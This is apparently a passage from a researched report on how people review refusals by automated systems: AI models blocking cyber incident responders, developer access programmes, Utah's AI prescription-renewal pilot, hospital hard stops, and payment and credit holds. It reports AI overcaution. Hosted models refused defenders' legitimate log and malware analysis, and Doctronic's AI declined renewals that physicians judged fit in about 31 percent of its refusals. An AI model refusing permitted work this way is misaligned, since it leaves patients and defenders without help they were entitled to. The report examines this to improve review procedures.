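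Some checks only slow a request down. In guidance from June 2026, OpenAI describes an extra automated check that holds a response until the system clears it. After many risky-looking requests, the check may run on everything the account sends, including work unrelated to security. New risky-looking requests extend this period, and pressing the feedback button doesn't immediately end it. Incident responders have to keep submitting malicious material, so they could prolong the checks by continuing to work.

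OpenAI's access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most security teams, covers incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and the development of working attacks, and only organisations can apply for it. Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard filters unless the customer has Red. Both tiers are for internal work only and are off by default.

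Reviewers at OpenAI decide who gets in. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed identity check. It now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still cannot override the result, and the company gives no target for a final decision. OpenAI has also removed some individual Blue members' access because of its own technical mistake, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Defenders can therefore lose access they already have before they need it.

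OpenAI gives different advice to customers who build their own security agents. It tells them to check each sensitive action against the approved scope, pause doubtful ones for human review, and block them if no review is available. That is reasonable for an agent about to shut down part of a hospital's network, but it doesn't solve Hugging Face's problem, where the filters had already blocked the work and the delay caused the harm.

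### Standing permission and case-by-case review

Both access programmes grant standing permission, which means that a verified user gets approval in advance for a class of requests that the system otherwise refuses. Anthropic said it had offered the Pentagon the same arrangement for missile defence. The review still takes time, but it happens before an emergency, when a delay of two days or even two weeks may do no harm.

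Identity is useful evidence in security work because defenders and attackers can submit the same text. Suppose filters block 1,000 requests to analyse attack logs, 900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. Suppose also that reviewers should override a block only when the chance of harm is below 1 percent, as in the first worked example. If reviewers see only the text, the chance of harm is 10 percent for every request, so all 1,000 stay blocked.

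Now suppose that half of the defenders hold standing permission, and so does one attacker who cheated the identity check. Among permission holders, the chance that a request is harmful is 1 in 451, or about 0.2 percent, so the filter can let their requests through. Among everyone else, it rises to 99 in 549, or 18 percent. The programme helps the 450 defenders who applied, but it makes the other 450 look more suspicious, which weakens the case for releasing any request from outside the programme. This effect grows as the programme works better.

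Standing permission covers a person and a class of work, so it doesn't involve assessing each request. An approved analyst may turn dishonest, or a thief may take over the analyst's account, without changing the identity on record. These risks explain much of what can look like bureaucracy in the two programmes. Strong login rules make account theft harder, retained data lets the developer spot abuse later, and the list of prohibited uses limits the damage.

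A reviewer who checks each request could notice that an approved analyst's log seems to come from somebody else's network. But that reviewer has to be on duty, understand malware and be able to establish who owns the system, all while the attack continues. Standing permission is better for predictable work, such as incident response, with individual reviews saved for requests that no permission tier covers. The developer can still examine a sample of what permission holders do without delaying them.

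### How the procedures would have fared in July

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall within the current scope of both Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. If the team had already had permission, it might have kept using hosted models. But both companies warn that approved users can still be blocked, and a log of more than 17,000 events from a real attack would be a severe test. Permission also wouldn't have kept the attacker's data on Hugging Face's own machines, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data.

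Applying for access during the attack would have been much less useful. Even if Anthropic had met its current two-day target, the team would have waited two days to begin work that took it hours with GLM-5.2. OpenAI has not published a target. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the blocks. Both companies already had access programmes in July, so her claim was too strong if taken literally, but it was fair for a team that discovers the problem in the middle of an attack. Cisco Talos, a security research group, similarly complains that analysts have to go back to doing the work by hand after each refusal.

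OpenCode, which makes a programming tool, had a similar experience in October 2026, when attackers targeted its systems for 48 hours without a break, according to its co-founder. Hosted models helped at first but began to refuse when the investigation reached code that might be malicious, according to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean account of reporting by Axios. OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue.

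Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity* explains that OpenCode had applied before the attack and that OpenAI happened to accept it while the attack was under way. The case supports applying early, but it doesn't show that a company can expect an answer if it applies during an attack. Neither account measures how much faster the work went after approval.

Before an incident, a hospital, bank or utility can apply to more than one developer for access, assign that access to named staff, and test it on the log of an old incident to find any remaining blocks. It should still keep a tested model on its own machines, because a developer can change its filter overnight or withdraw permission.

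### Proposals for an emergency route

In an opinion piece in Mint, students at Yale Law School propose an emergency line for victims of cyberattacks in the United States. Victims who called would get temporary, monitored access to leading models without the usual filters, perhaps for 72 hours. The students suggest that the government help verify callers. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, already knows nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations through its free scanning service, and since late 2022 it has issued more than 4,300 warnings to organisations under attack. Lying to a government agency is also a crime, which might deter impostors.

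This would fill a gap, because neither developer describes an emergency route in its access rules. Anthropic launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October, but Exame's *E se a IA sair do controle?* (2026) describes it as models, engineering help and threat research for companies that protect industrial systems. That description includes nothing that would help a utility with an urgent block outside working hours.

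The proposal's threat of prosecution would do little to deter an attacker abroad, and 72 hours without filters is long enough to do serious damage. It would be safer to relax the filters only as far as Defense Access does and keep the prohibited uses blocked. Requests would also come in bursts. Mint reports that a single criminal gang had broken into at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators, and a newly discovered flaw in common software could lead hundreds of victims to call on the same day. Like Waymo's remote staff during the blackout, the people checking callers would then face their longest queue when delay did the most harm. Checking organisations in advance would shorten that queue, because staff would then only need to confirm during an attack that the caller represents the organisation.

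## Reviewing refusals in medicine

American medicine already has the kind of emergency line that the Yale students want for victims of cyberattacks. A doctor whose patient may die can call the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at any hour and ask to use an unapproved drug. Most medical refusals take longer to resolve. An insurer may take days to decide whether it will pay for a treatment, and a hospital's prescribing software may hold an order until a pharmacist releases it.

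The best direct evidence comes from Utah, where doctors have reviewed an AI system's refusals to renew prescriptions. Figures on insurers' denials are harder to classify because they mix denials by software with denials by staff. Prescribing alerts and the FDA's telephone line involve no AI, so they are only analogies.

### Insurers' denials of treatment

Many American insurers will pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets their approval first, a requirement known as prior authorization. After a refusal, the doctor can still provide the treatment if the patient or the hospital pays for it. But few patients can afford an operation or a course of scans, so for most, a refusal to pay has the same effect as a refusal to treat.

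#### Deadlines and reasons

Since January 2026, rules from CMS (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, have required insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. The deadlines cover Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. They don't cover requests for drugs or the plans sold on the federal insurance exchange.

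The law firm Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* explains that an insurer must decide sooner if the patient's condition requires it, but can also extend the time for a standard request to 14 days in total. For private Medicare and Medicaid plans, the rule halved the standard limit but left the urgent limit at 72 hours. An urgent request that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday can still wait until 6 p.m. on Monday if the patient's condition allows it. The rule does not automatically approve a request when the insurer misses the deadline, so a late request stays blocked.

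Insurers must now give a specific reason for each denial, which CMS expects will help doctors resubmit requests. From January 2027, most of them must also run software that shows doctors whether the insurer has approved a request, denied it or needs more information. That would separate refusals caused by missing information from disagreements about treatment. A doctor who learns that the insurer lacks a test result can send it the same day and avoid an unnecessary appeal.

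#### How often appeals succeed

Each insurer also had to post its first annual figures on its website by 31 March 2026. The rule requires the shares of requests that the insurer approved, denied and approved after appeal. It also requires average and median decision times, which do not show how long the slowest cases took.

KFF, a health policy research group, counted nearly 50 million requests to Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The insurers denied 3.2 million of them. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed denials.

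The overturn rate of four fifths doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrongful. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal often adds evidence the insurer had not seen. The reversals came to about 10 percent of all denials, but many patients with good cases probably never appealed. A random sample avoids this problem because it includes denials that nobody contested. The US health department's inspector general examined 250 denials issued by large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a much better estimate of wrongful refusals than the overturn rate, although it is old and doesn't show which denials began with software.

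#### Laws that require a clinician

Some states do not allow software to deny treatment by itself. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* (Knight) describes Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on somebody else's recommendation. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical question to make such decisions.

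Both laws apply to refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. Since only refusals require paying for a clinician's time, an insurer has some reason to approve cheap treatments automatically. But the clinician who reviews a denial works for the insurer, which saves money when the denial stands. Knight, in an article from the vendor CureIS Healthcare, argues that reviewers with long queues approve batches of recommendations without the time or context to test them. The insurer's records then contain a name and a time for each case, whether or not the medical director read the file.

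She recommends that insurers preserve the exact data, rules and recommendation that existed at the time of each decision. The advice is sound, even though vendors have an interest in selling better record-keeping. Without those records, an auditor can't tell whether a medical director made a poor decision or a reasonable one based on poor information.

#### Evidence that delay does harm

Much of the evidence on delay consists of doctors' opinions. Ensemble Health Partners' *CMS Tightens Prior Authorization Time Frame in Final Rule* cites figures in which 94 percent of physicians reported that prior authorization delayed care, and 46 percent said it had led to urgent or emergency care. Doctors are well placed to notice such cases, but they also dislike the paperwork. The percentages also count a doctor who remembers one bad case the same as a doctor who sees one every week. So the figures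 show that many doctors have encountered harmful delays, but not that a large share of patients have. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare patients who got quick decisions with similar patients who got slow ones.

### Hard stops at the bedside

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, but doctors ignore most of the warnings. Hospitals therefore sometimes use a *hard stop*, which blocks the order until the prescriber takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy. A hard stop resembles a refusal that fails closed, with the pharmacist as reviewer.

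In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the hospital already telephoned doctors who prescribed the pair, but some doctors continued anyway. Strom and Schinnar (2011) give a fuller account of the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

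The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two groups. In one group, the software blocked the second drug and displayed an explanation. In the other, pharmacists kept telephoning as before. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exemption only seven times.

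The main measure was whether the clinician ordered the same drug again within 10 minutes. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57 percent of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have set off the alert. The hard stop worked best in its first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect, although a difference remained at the end.

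#### Why the trial stopped early

The researchers checked for harm every month and found four patients whose treatment the hard stop had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got the preventive dose they needed. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board considered the disruptions serious enough to end the trial. The same board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert.

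Of the 52 patients in that group whose orders set off the alert, four, or about one in 13, had a disruption of this kind. The trial doesn't show whether the hard stop did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to examine the records of patients who received both drugs to learn how many bled. The researchers changed how often the hospital refused an order without measuring either H or D from the earlier formula.

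The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It included an instruction to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed, but doctors who wanted warfarin were told only to discontinue the antibiotic, even if their need was urgent. Two of the four disruptions involved warfarin. A refusal notice should therefore explain how to get an urgent exception for every kind of request the software blocks. A pharmacist could have released either drug within minutes, so a wait of three days suggests that nobody was keeping track of the order after the software blocked it.

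Later research on hard stops has been more favorable. In a 2018 systematic review, Powers and colleagues found that most studies reported improvements, though some also reported delayed care and workarounds. Strom, quoted in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, would keep hard stops for situations with no alternative, such as an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The argument for locked refusals is similar. Some patients, however, need both warfarin and the antibiotic, and a doctor can manage the risk with blood tests.

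### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The rules are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the system finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply.

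#### What the system must refuse

The agreement bars the system from renewing controlled substances or any drug outside an approved list of about 190. The system also can't start a new drug or change a dose. The AI can't override these refusals, so a patient who wants something different has to see a clinician.

Other cases go to a physician with a Utah licence. The system must hand over a case if it finds conflicting information, if the case is too complex for its rules, or if there are signs that the drug may be causing problems. It also checks Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions, and hands over the case if a more recent prescription has a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any of the AI's renewals to one.

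The arrangement is weaker for patients whom the system cannot identify or whose label it cannot read. They receive an apology and an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two days' tablets left has a clinical problem, which support staff may not recognise. The agreement provides for immediate attention from a physician in urgent cases, but sets no time limit for that or any other handover.

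Physicians check the system's work in three phases. They review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and each quarter analyze the cases that the system handed over. Doctronic must also report how often physicians agree with the AI's denials and with its approvals. Few of the arrangements described so far measure both.

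#### What the doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations and asked for more information in the rest, which then went to a second physician. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed 69 percent of the time and judged it too cautious in the other 31 percent.

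The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests, on the assumption that physicians assessed every refusal.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | First physician agreed: 655. Only the second agreed: 43. Neither agreed: 22 |
| Decline and hand over | 280 | Appropriate: 193. Overly cautious: 87 |

By this count, the system wrongly refused about 11 percent of the requests that physicians considered fit for renewal. The figures are direct evidence of what people find when they review an AI system's refusals. They are more useful than an overturn rate from appeals because physicians reviewed refusals without waiting for patients to complain.

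They also have serious limits. The pilot was still in its first phase, which covers only 250 patients. If there were 70 refusals, for example, the true share of overly cautious ones could be anywhere from about 20 to 40 percent because of sampling error alone. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which gains from approving more renewals. An approval counted as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it, which is an easier test than requiring both to accept it. Fierce Healthcare describes no second opinion on the refusals.

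State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, describes the system's overcaution as good. That is reasonable for the first phase, because a physician decides every case and a needless handover does little harm. Needless handovers will do more harm once approved renewals go straight to the pharmacy while refused ones wait for a physician. A wrongful refusal could then harm patients who run out of a blood pressure drug. Under the agreement, the time from request to pharmacy won't be measured until the third phase.

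Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would reduce the 87 needless handovers, but it would probably also lead to more than 22 approvals that neither physician supports.

#### The dispute over who should decide

In April 2026, the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which it had learned about only after the system went live. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reported that the board's letter called refilling a prescription a job for licensed practitioners because each refill requires a fresh assessment. The state declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). This answered the board's worry about the first phase but not about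 the later ones. The American College of Physicians (ACP) therefore urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

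It is unclear how many decisions physicians will review in the second phase. Under the agreement, they review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases. If the system made 22 unsupported approvals in every 1,000 requests, physicians could find all of them by reviewing every request, but only about two by reviewing a 10 percent sample.

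Utah's newer pilots give regulators more control. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes creams and gels for acne. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That makes the reviewer more independent than Doctronic's own staff. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and needs written permission from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Its system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A patient who screens positive needs to reach a person within minutes, which a queue for ordinary renewals can't guarantee.

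#### How this compares with tests of medical models

Utah's 11 percent is close to the average rate in the robotic health attendant tests described earlier, and far above the rates *HealMed* found for medical questions. But the tasks have little in common. Acting on a patient carries more risk than answering a question about asthma, so there is more reason to refuse.

A hospital could measure how often its AI system wrongly refuses requests by giving it a few hundred past requests that the hospital's pharmacists had approved and counting the refusals. The sample should include requests about opioids, sedatives and overdoses, because refusals are likely to be concentrated there and an average over all requests would hide them.

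### Approval by telephone

The FDA's emergency route lets a doctor treat one patient with an unapproved drug. It applies when the patient has a serious or life-threatening condition, no comparable treatment exists and there is no time for a written request. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, because the FDA can't compel it to. The doctor explains the case by telephone, and treatment can begin as soon as an FDA official authorises it. The doctor must then send the paperwork within 15 working days and notify the hospital's ethics committee within five. Without an emergency, the doctor has to apply in writing first and may wait up to 30 days.

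Several features of this arrangement would suit a hospital's review of AI refusals. The official is on duty and has the authority to decide, so nobody has to convene a committee. The criteria are set before the call, which keeps it short. The official also talks to a doctor who has examined the patient, so the decision can take into account details that a form might omit.

Reviewers who leave the paperwork until later may remember their reasons differently once they know how the patient fared. A hospital can reduce this risk by having them write two sentences at the time and complete the record afterwards.

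The FDA says it authorises more than 99 percent of requests for this kind of access, including non-emergency ones. That could be because doctors and manufacturers screen out weak cases before they call, or because officials refuse too rarely, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

### A hospital procedure for one urgent order

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a resident physician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient with severe pneumonia, and the hospital's AI prescribing assistant refuses the order because the patient takes warfarin. The patient needs the first dose by 3 a.m., and a nurse needs 20 minutes to prepare and give it. The target for a decision is therefore 2:35, based on the earlier calculation of response times. This example is invented, and a real hospital would need its own clinical rules.

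| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | AI assistant | Blocks the order, gives the resident the reason and the number to call, and pages the duty pharmacist with the order and the patient's record |
| 2:03 | Resident | Enters the time by which the patient needs the dose |
| 2:05 | Duty pharmacist | Accepts the case and checks kidney function, allergies and the latest clotting test |
| 2:10 | Duty pharmacist | Telephones the resident to ask why this drug is necessary and whether another would do |
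| 2:15 | Senior physician on call | Takes over the case if the pharmacist has not accepted it |
| 2:20 | Reviewer | Upholds or overrides the refusal and writes two sentences of reasons |
| 2:25 | AI assistant | After an override, applies its locked rules again and then releases the order |
| 2:30 | Ward nurse | Checks the patient and prepares the dose |
| 2:35 | Senior physician on call | If nobody has decided, starts the alternative treatment that the hospital has agreed in advance |

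The pharmacist can attach conditions to the override, such as a clotting test in the morning and a lower dose of warfarin. The resident can't release the order, however urgent it is, because they made the request. The pharmacist can't release a drug if the patient has a recorded life-threatening allergy to it, because the hospital has locked that refusal. If the pharmacist upholds the refusal, the call at 2:10 should already have produced another treatment, so that the patient doesn't wait while the two of them start again.

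If nobody answers, the order stays blocked and the fallback starts. This works only if the fallback is quick to prepare and safe for this patient. If there is no fallback, the senior physician has to decide personally by 2:35, and the hospital needs a second senior physician to call in case the first is in surgery.

Every blocked order also goes on a list that the ward's staff read at each change of shift. It stays there until the patient receives the drug or a doctor cancels the order. Such a list would probably have shortened the delays in the Pennsylvania trial, where patients went without a drug for days. On the next working day, the hospital's medication safety officer reads the record and completes any missing details with the reviewer. The review board later examines a sample of these cases, including upheld refusals, and considers whether the rule about warfarin should change.

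If the developer's filter, rather than the hospital's own rule, has blocked the order, the pharmacist can't override the refusal. The resident should enter the order by hand in the ordinary prescribing system, where the pharmacist checks it like any other. A hospital that installs an AI assistant should keep at least one manual ordering screen on each ward.

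## Reviewing refusals in finance

Banks sometimes have far less time than hospitals to review a refusal. An instant payment in euros must arrive within 10 seconds, and no analyst can investigate a suspicious transfer that quickly. Stock exchanges try to rule on disputed trades in about half an hour, and lenders may take weeks over a credit application.

The rules on payments and credit apply directly to automated holds and denials, whether or not the software uses AI, but there is little direct evidence of how well reviewers decide. Disputed trades are only an analogy, because the official decides whether to undo a trade that has already happened. Central bankers' comments in 2026 were about people approving AI agents' actions, so they also apply to refusals only by analogy.

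### How an analyst clears a held payment

Banks run two main kinds of filter on payments. A fraud filter estimates how likely it is that a criminal made the payment or tricked the customer into making it, using signs such as an unusual amount, a new payee or an unfamiliar device. A sanctions filter compares names with lists of people and organisations that the bank may not pay. Because spellings vary, it also flags near matches, so it stops many payments involving people whose names merely resemble one on a list.

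To clear a fraud alert, an analyst compares the payment with the customer's past behaviour and may call the customer on a number already on file. The call is less useful in authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where the criminal persuades the customer to send the money. The customer believes the payment is genuine and may insist on it, sometimes after the criminal has coached them on what to tell the bank. The analyst therefore needs evidence from another source, such as the payee's bank.

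Sanctions alerts are often easier to review. A date of birth or an address can show that the payee is not the sanctioned person, so many of these alerts are missing-fact refusals. A true match is a locked refusal, and nobody at the bank may release the money without a government licence.

Payments suspected of involving money laundering follow a different procedure. In the UK, a bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make the payment. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the law treats that as consent. But the bank often can't tell the customer why the payment is late, because that might alert a criminal. An honest customer then has no chance to give the explanation that would clear the payment.

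### The ten-second limit

Sanctions checks caused particular trouble for instant payments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains that banks used to check the payer and payee in each transfer. These checks flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them wrongly. Banks could not investigate the flagged transfers within the time limit, so they rejected them.

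Hiring more analysts would not have solved this. Suppose a bank handles a million instant transfers a day, flags 0.5 percent of them and needs four minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Even if the bank hired enough analysts, each review would still take 24 times as long as the law allows for the whole transfer.

Since January 2025, the regulation has therefore required banks that offer instant euro payments in the euro area to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. Banks may not repeat that check during an instant transfer. National laws must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks these rules at 10 percent of annual turnover or more.

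An analyst can now settle a doubtful match once, and the decision applies to all of that customer's transfers until the lists or the customer's details change. The bank also knows more about its own customer than about a stranger named in a payment. Waymo similarly spares its remote staff repeated questions by marking blackout areas.

Under the new method, neither bank screens the other's customer against these lists during the transfer, so each relies on the other to do its checks properly. The method covers only the EU's asset freezes and its bans on providing funds to named people. Banks must still comply with other sanctions and with money-laundering law, and any check they make during an instant transfer has to fit into the 10 seconds. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation by then, the payment fails and the bank must restore the payer's account at once. The payer may be able to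 use an ordinary transfer instead, which gives an analyst more time.

The regulation also requires a check before the time limit starts. When a customer enters an account number and a name, the bank must compare them and warn the customer if they don't match. If they almost match, the bank shows the customer the name on the account. The customer can still send the money, but the bank isn't liable for a payment to the wrong account if it did the check correctly. Letting customers override the warning works well when they have made a typing mistake, but badly when a criminal is coaching them over the phone.

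Customers can also ask for a limit on their instant payments. If a payment would exceed it, the bank must refuse the payment and explain how to change the limit. Because customers can do this at any time and with immediate effect, the limit offers little protection against APP fraud, though it would help against a thief who had stolen the phone but couldn't change the settings.

### Extra time in the UK and the United States

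The UK has given banks longer to investigate suspected fraud. Normally, a payment must reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. According to the official explanatory memorandum, reproduced by Better Regulation, a bank may now delay some payments by up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Under the UK government's *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024*, the bank had to establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, so it could not use the extra time to find them.

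The delay can last much longer than 72 hours, because the limit is the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order. A payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. However, the delay must last no longer than the bank needs to contact the payer or others, such as the police. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. There is an exception if telling the customer would be unlawful, according to TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*.

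The bank is also liable for interest and charges that the delay causes its customer, even if it never makes the payment. This gives it some reason to decide quickly, but fraud can cost it much more. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. If a bank delays a genuine £50,000 payment for three days and owes interest at 5 percent, it pays about £21. If it releases a fraudulent payment of the same size, it may owe the victim £25,000. A bank that considered only its own losses would hold any payment with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being fraud.

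The requirement for reasonable grounds is meant to prevent this. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) describes the aim as preventing APP fraud while minimising the effect on legitimate payments. TLT explains that the regulator expects an objective factual basis, not just speculation. A high score from a fraud model might not be enough if nobody at the bank can identify the facts behind it.

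In the United States, the receiving bank can get extra time to check an instant payment. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, the bank can accept a transfer without posting it, so the money reaches the bank but not yet the customer's account. The bank can do this if it has reasonable cause to believe that the customer isn't entitled or permitted to receive the money. If the check finds nothing wrong, the bank posts the payment. Otherwise it can send the money back, or freeze it if sanctions law requires.

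This is an example of carrying out the reversible part of an action during review. It also leaves the decision to the payee's bank, which can see whether the payee opened the account last week and has been emptying it after every deposit. The sending bank can't see that, but it knows the payer and can telephone them. The best review would combine both banks' information, which the British rule allows by letting the sending bank contact others during the delay.

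### How many blocked payments are genuine

Public figures on wrongly blocked payments are scarce. The European Union reported that "the large majority" of sanctions flags were false, but gave no percentage. Its regulation requires banks to report each year the share of payments they reject because of asset-freeze sanctions, counting domestic and cross-border payments separately. The first reporting period ran from October 2022 to the end of 2024, just before the new checks began, so later reports could show whether rejections fell, but they won't directly show how many were wrongful. The European Commission must evaluate the change by October 2028.

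There is better evidence that fraud filters can improve. In 2018, Roy Wedge and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a test of a program that used more information about each customer's normal spending. On 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank, it wrongly flagged 54 percent fewer genuine payments than the bank's existing system. The study is now old, and some of the researchers had a company based on the method. It measured the filter alone, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining mistakes an analyst would have corrected. Tests of the methods described earlier for dividing fraud cases among analysts did include review, but the analysts were simulated.

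### Refused credit

A loan applicant can usually wait longer than someone making a payment, so the law can focus more on reasons and appeals. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. After a refusal, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application failed the company's internal standards. According to Mondaq, these duties still apply when AI makes or supports the decision.

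If an application is incomplete, the lender can send a notice that lists the missing information and sets a reasonable deadline for providing it. The notice is a missing-fact refusal with a timeout, because the lender no longer has to consider the application if the applicant misses the deadline.

Regulation B does not give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan because her credit file lists a repaid debt as unpaid. The notice tells her that the debt was the reason, and she can ask the credit bureau to correct its file and then apply again. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and the car may be sold by then.

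The EU's consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, adds a right to human intervention. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, the applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must inform rejected applicants of this right. Member countries had to pass national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026. Applicants rely on their own country's law, so any delay in passing or applying it would weaken the right in practice.

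The directive's right also applies to decisions that are only partly automated, so it covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, which the SCHUFA case concerned. But the directive sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the first decision. It also allows the lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. To overturn a refusal, a reviewer therefore has to find something wrong or missing in the assessment and can't make an exception out of sympathy.

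Reviewers who uphold a credit refusal rarely learn whether they were right, because nobody finds out whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman avoided this problem in *Expanding Credit Access* (2010). A South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. These applicants were better off on a wide range of measures than similar applicants who were not selected, and there was some evidence that the loans were profitable. The experiment is direct evidence that overriding credit refusals can help, at least in borderline cases, though it concerns one lender and short-term loans at high interest rates. A lender could run a smaller version to estimate how many of its refusals are wrongful.

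### Cancelling mistaken trades

Stock exchanges have long ruled on urgent disputes over mistaken trades, such as when a trader types an extra zero or faulty software sells a share for a fraction of its value. American exchanges share similar rules for cancelling these "clearly erroneous" trades.

Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a firm must normally ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. If an exchange official asks either side for more information, that side has 30 minutes to supply it. The official generally decides within 30 minutes of the request for review, and always before trading begins the next day. The short deadline stops a firm from waiting to see whether a bad trade turns profitable before it complains. It also protects the firm on the other side, which may already have made further trades that depend on the first.

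The official compares the price of the trade with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. Outside regular trading hours, for example, a trade in a share worth more than $50 qualifies for cancellation if the two prices differ by at least 6 percent of the reference price. These thresholds leave the official relatively little to judge, which is one reason the decision can be quick.

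The losing side has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of an exchange regulator and representatives of two member firms. A firm that loses the appeal pays $500, a trivial sum in most such disputes. If a mistake affects so many trades that the market needs an immediate answer, the exchange can rule out appeals.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, using a 60 percent price threshold that they chose afterwards. Traders could not have known beforehand which trades would stand, and someone who sold at 59 percent below the earlier price got no relief. Regulators then approved fixed thresholds for errors that affect many shares at once. A review desk that expects surges should likewise decide in advance how to handle a batch of similar refusals.

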